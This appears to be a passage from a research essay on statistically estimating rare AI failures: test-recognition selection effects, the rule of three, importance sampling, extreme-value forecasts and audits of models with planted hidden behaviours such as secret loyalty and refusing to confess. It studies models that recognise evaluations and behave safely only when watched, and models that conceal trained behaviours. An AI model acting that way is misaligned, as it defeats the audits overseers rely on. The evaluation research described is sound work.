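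| Tests passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models remaining | 1,000 | 198 | 110 | 94 | 86 |
| Share that are safe | 10% | 45% | 74% | 78% | 77% |
| Share that recognise tests | 2% | 10% | 18% | 21% | 23% |

The first two tests remove most of the ordinary unsafe models, and by the fourth almost none are left. Each further test rejects some safe models, while all 20 unsafe models that recognise tests still pass, so adding more tests of the same kind makes the selected group slightly worse.

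A search that redraws at random can only find models that already recognise tests. A hill-climbing search can do more harm because it builds on whatever scored well. If some training data makes a model better at recognising audits, the model's score may rise, and later methods may use more of the same data. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without any code that a monitor would forbid.

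In the larger experiments, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by separately rating how aware each model seemed of being evaluated. They rejected any method that raised this rating significantly above the untrained model's, and used the same rule when training Opus 4.8. In the GLM-4-32B experiment, 63 of the 73 rejections were only for refusing harmless requests, so increases in visible awareness cannot have been common.

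This is weak evidence about hidden awareness. The rating came from a judge reading the same audit conversations, and the judge could miss a model that recognised the test without giving any sign of it. If the search favours such models, the rating will stay low even as hidden awareness becomes more common.

Chen and colleagues propose research on turning a few examples of a new failure into realistic tests that the target model would find hard to recognise as tests. A developer could also compare a model's behaviour in audits with its behaviour in records of ordinary use, which should lack the cues that reveal a test. If a method improves audit scores much more than behaviour in ordinary use, the search may have selected for the ability to recognise tests.

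## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a developer draws $n$ prompts at random from real use, runs the model once on each, and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

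If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of sets of 3,000 tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the tests put a bound only on the rate of failures the judge would catch, which is $0.6p$. The bound on $p$ then rises to $5/n$, or 0.17% with 3,000 tests.

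Over a hundred million uses, a rate of 0.1% means 100,000 failures, and 0.17% means about 167,000. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean tests can't show that. To lower the bound to 100 failures, the developer would need three million clean tests, or five million with the weaker judge.

The bound also applies only to the average over all uses. If 1% of prompts are in Korean, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and the bound for Korean alone is about 10%. Repeating prompts doesn't replace drawing new ones. If 0.5% of prompts always cause a failure, a test that sends 300 prompts ten times each has a 22% chance of including none of them, while 3,000 separate prompts will almost certainly include some.

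### Why prompts chosen by a search give no such bound

The rule of three requires a random sample of the prompts in use. A search instead picks prompts that look likely to cause a failure. Finding nothing can therefore be stronger evidence of safety, but only for the kinds of prompt the search can reach.

Suppose one use in 1,000 includes a long legal contract, and the model fails on half of these. That makes 50,000 failures in a hundred million uses. A search over short questions will find none of them, even with a million tests, while 3,000 prompts drawn at random from actual use have a 78% chance of including at least one failure.

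Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can miss failures because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst one. It can also find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them.

### Importance sampling

Selected prompts can still give an estimate of the failure rate if the researcher knows how much more often the search picks each prompt than real users would. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability under a sampler that favours likely failures. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate from $k$ draws as

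$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the sampler makes certain prompts 1,000 times as common as they are in use, each failure on them counts as a thousandth of a failure. If half the draws are failures of this kind, the estimate is 0.0005.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on very small models with one, two or four layers. They wanted to know how often a random string of tokens would make a model output one particular rare token next. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling almost always returns zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. To get the true values, they ran each model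 about 4.3 billion times on each type of input.

Importance sampling gives an estimate above zero only if it finds at least one failure. When failures are hard to find, its estimate of zero is hardly more informative than an unsuccessful search. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried *activation extrapolation*, which needs no example of the failure. Their main version records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, just before the model computes its output. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, and some of them may produce the rare token even though none of the real inputs did.

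Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than the other approach, and that both beat plain sampling. But they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero. Nobody has those true probabilities for a failure too rare to sample.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed this adjustment and repeated the comparison on the same models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high, most of all for the rarest tokens, probably because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent, although uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

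Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, is about as likely as thirty steps all succeeding when each has a 50% chance. The method starts with a set of ordinary activations, discards those furthest from producing the rare token, replaces them with altered copies of the others, and repeats. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token. It did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method did better because its errors were usually overestimates.

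Even the "true" values are rough for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. A larger limitation is that both studies used tiny models and strings of independently chosen tokens, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a commercial model with real prompts.

### Rare replies to a single prompt

A prompt that looks safe after one reply may still cause a failure when it is sent again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without a jailbreak. They compared one reply, made of the most probable words, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

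| | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from false alarms, which add up over 10,000 replies. They must have been very rare among Olmo's replies, because the judge flagged nothing for 82% of the requests.

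Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the replies instead of the prompts, to avoid sampling 10,000 replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and sampled replies from that version. They then reduced the weight of each harmful reply according to how much more likely the unsafe version was to write it than the original model. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

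These estimates showed that rewording a request can change the risk by several orders of magnitude. The estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 0.0015 for a rewording with the same meaning. The first figure is far too small to check against 10,000 ordinary replies, but the gap suggests that finding no harmful replies to one wording is weak evidence that another wording is safe.

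This method needs access to the model's parameters, and it depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If half of the original's harmful replies are of a kind the unsafe version almost never writes, the estimate will usually be about half the true value.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model. Their program pauses partway through the replies and groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure. Suppose 4 of 100 partial replies look dangerous. Each reply starts with a weight of 0.01, so the dangerous group has a total weight of 0.04. The program then generates 50 continuations from each group, so each one in the dangerous group has a weight of $0.04/50$, or 0.0008. If five of those end in failure and none of the others do,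 the estimated probability of failure is 0.004.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the program forms the groups. But plain sampling is also right on average, and it still estimates zero nearly every time when a failure is very rare. The method saves work only if the groups separate dangerous beginnings from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to separate them, so they also need access to those activations.

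### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to predict failures that a small test hasn't yet produced. They measure the probability $p$ that each prompt causes a failure. This can differ greatly between two prompts even if neither has caused one so far. They convert it into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and write $S(\psi)$ for the share of prompts with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores $\ln S$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with a negative slope $a$. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ prompts should be close to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, so setting $S = 1/n$ gives the forecast:

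$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line gives a failure probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the top 1% of prompts and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the top 0.1%. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, which is a factor of two thirds. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by two thirds again.

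| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the target would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes only a single run of the model. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

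The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually useful but sometimes fails badly. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

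A model is much less likely to produce one exact sentence than to produce some harmful reply. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities came from 100 to 500 replies per prompt, so they had less room to vary. When the method predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, it was right in 75% of cases.

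Risk can come from many prompts that each rarely cause a failure, as well as from the worst one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### When the forecast misses a kind of prompt

The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Even then, it can fail if the test includes none of the most dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

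One forecast used 250 prompts to predict the worst score among 2,050 others and was too low by a factor of about 60. This example was chosen for its large error, but the forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the sample. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 1,000 has a 22% chance of appearing in a sample of 250 and an 87% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,050. If it is missing from the sample of 250, the scores used to fit the forecast line contain no information about it.

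This may also explain why the earlier results were better. Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, so those prompts probably varied less than real messages do. Angell and colleagues also report reliable forecasts for 70% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, based on the other 30%. But they split the set at random, so different wordings of the same request appeared in both parts.

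Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 for a model instructed to keep a password secret. Such training can also make leaks more likely, because a forecast becomes more accurate if the model reliably leaks the password. In an early version, the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The final version blocks changes that would raise a score.

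Training on the forecast brings back the risk that the model learns only to improve its score. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

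### Planting failures to measure the miss rate

The methods above estimate how often a model fails, but a developer also needs to know how often a search misses a failure that exists. One way to measure this is to train a known failure into a copy of the model, confirm that the copy shows it, and run the search without using any information about the failure. Repeating this with many failures gives a miss rate, which includes failures that the search never triggered and those that it triggered but the judge didn't flag.

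The miss rate determines how reassuring an empty search is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a certain kind of hidden failure. If the search finds 80% of such failures, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. If it finds 20% of them, the chance falls only to 44%.

Measuring a search's miss rate takes many planted failures. If a search finds 12 of 20, its estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%. The audit by Treutlein and colleagues caught all three planted saboteur models, but a method that catches only 37% of such models would catch all three about 5% of the time.

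In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattering the user, opposing AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked directly. The benchmark compares sets of tools by how often an investigating agent discovers the behaviour with them. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the target.

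Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Training the models more strongly not to confess made audits even harder. A search's miss rate therefore varies with how the model was trained, even when the behaviour is the same.

A planted failure may also be weak or absent. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and do so more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, by a margin clearly above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. If a search found the planted behaviour in those seven and nothing in the other six, its miss rate would appear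 to be 46%, although there may have been little to find in the six. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters to bring out hidden behaviour, worked on all seven.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

Removing the models that fail such a check makes the count fairer, but it leaves the failures that are easiest to see. A search could find every failure that appears on more than half of its trigger prompts and still miss every failure that appears once in 100,000 uses. To learn how the miss rate depends on rarity, researchers would have to plant failures that occur at several rates.

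Planted failures can be harder to find than natural ones in another respect. For example, the AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while many natural failures, such as a wrong answer to an oddly worded question, involve no concealment. AuditBench also found a difference between behaviours planted through documents and those planted through demonstrations, which suggests that a behaviour's origin affects how easy it is to detect. Natural failures arise from a model's whole training, so they may be easier or harder to detect than failures planted by either method.

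Planted failures are also limited to the ones people think of, and the same people often design the searches. A partial remedy is to test a new search on an old model whose failures users discovered after its release, though this still leaves out any failures that users never noticed.

Two searches of the same model can give a rough count of the natural failures both missed. Suppose one search finds 40 distinct failures, another finds 30, and 20 of them are the same. The second search found half of the first one's failures, so if it also found half of all failures, the total is 60. Together the searches found 50, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate requires the searches to be independent. If both tend to find the same easy failures, the overlap will be too large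 and more failures will remain than the estimate suggests. Searches that use the same pool of prompts or the same judge are likely to have this problem.
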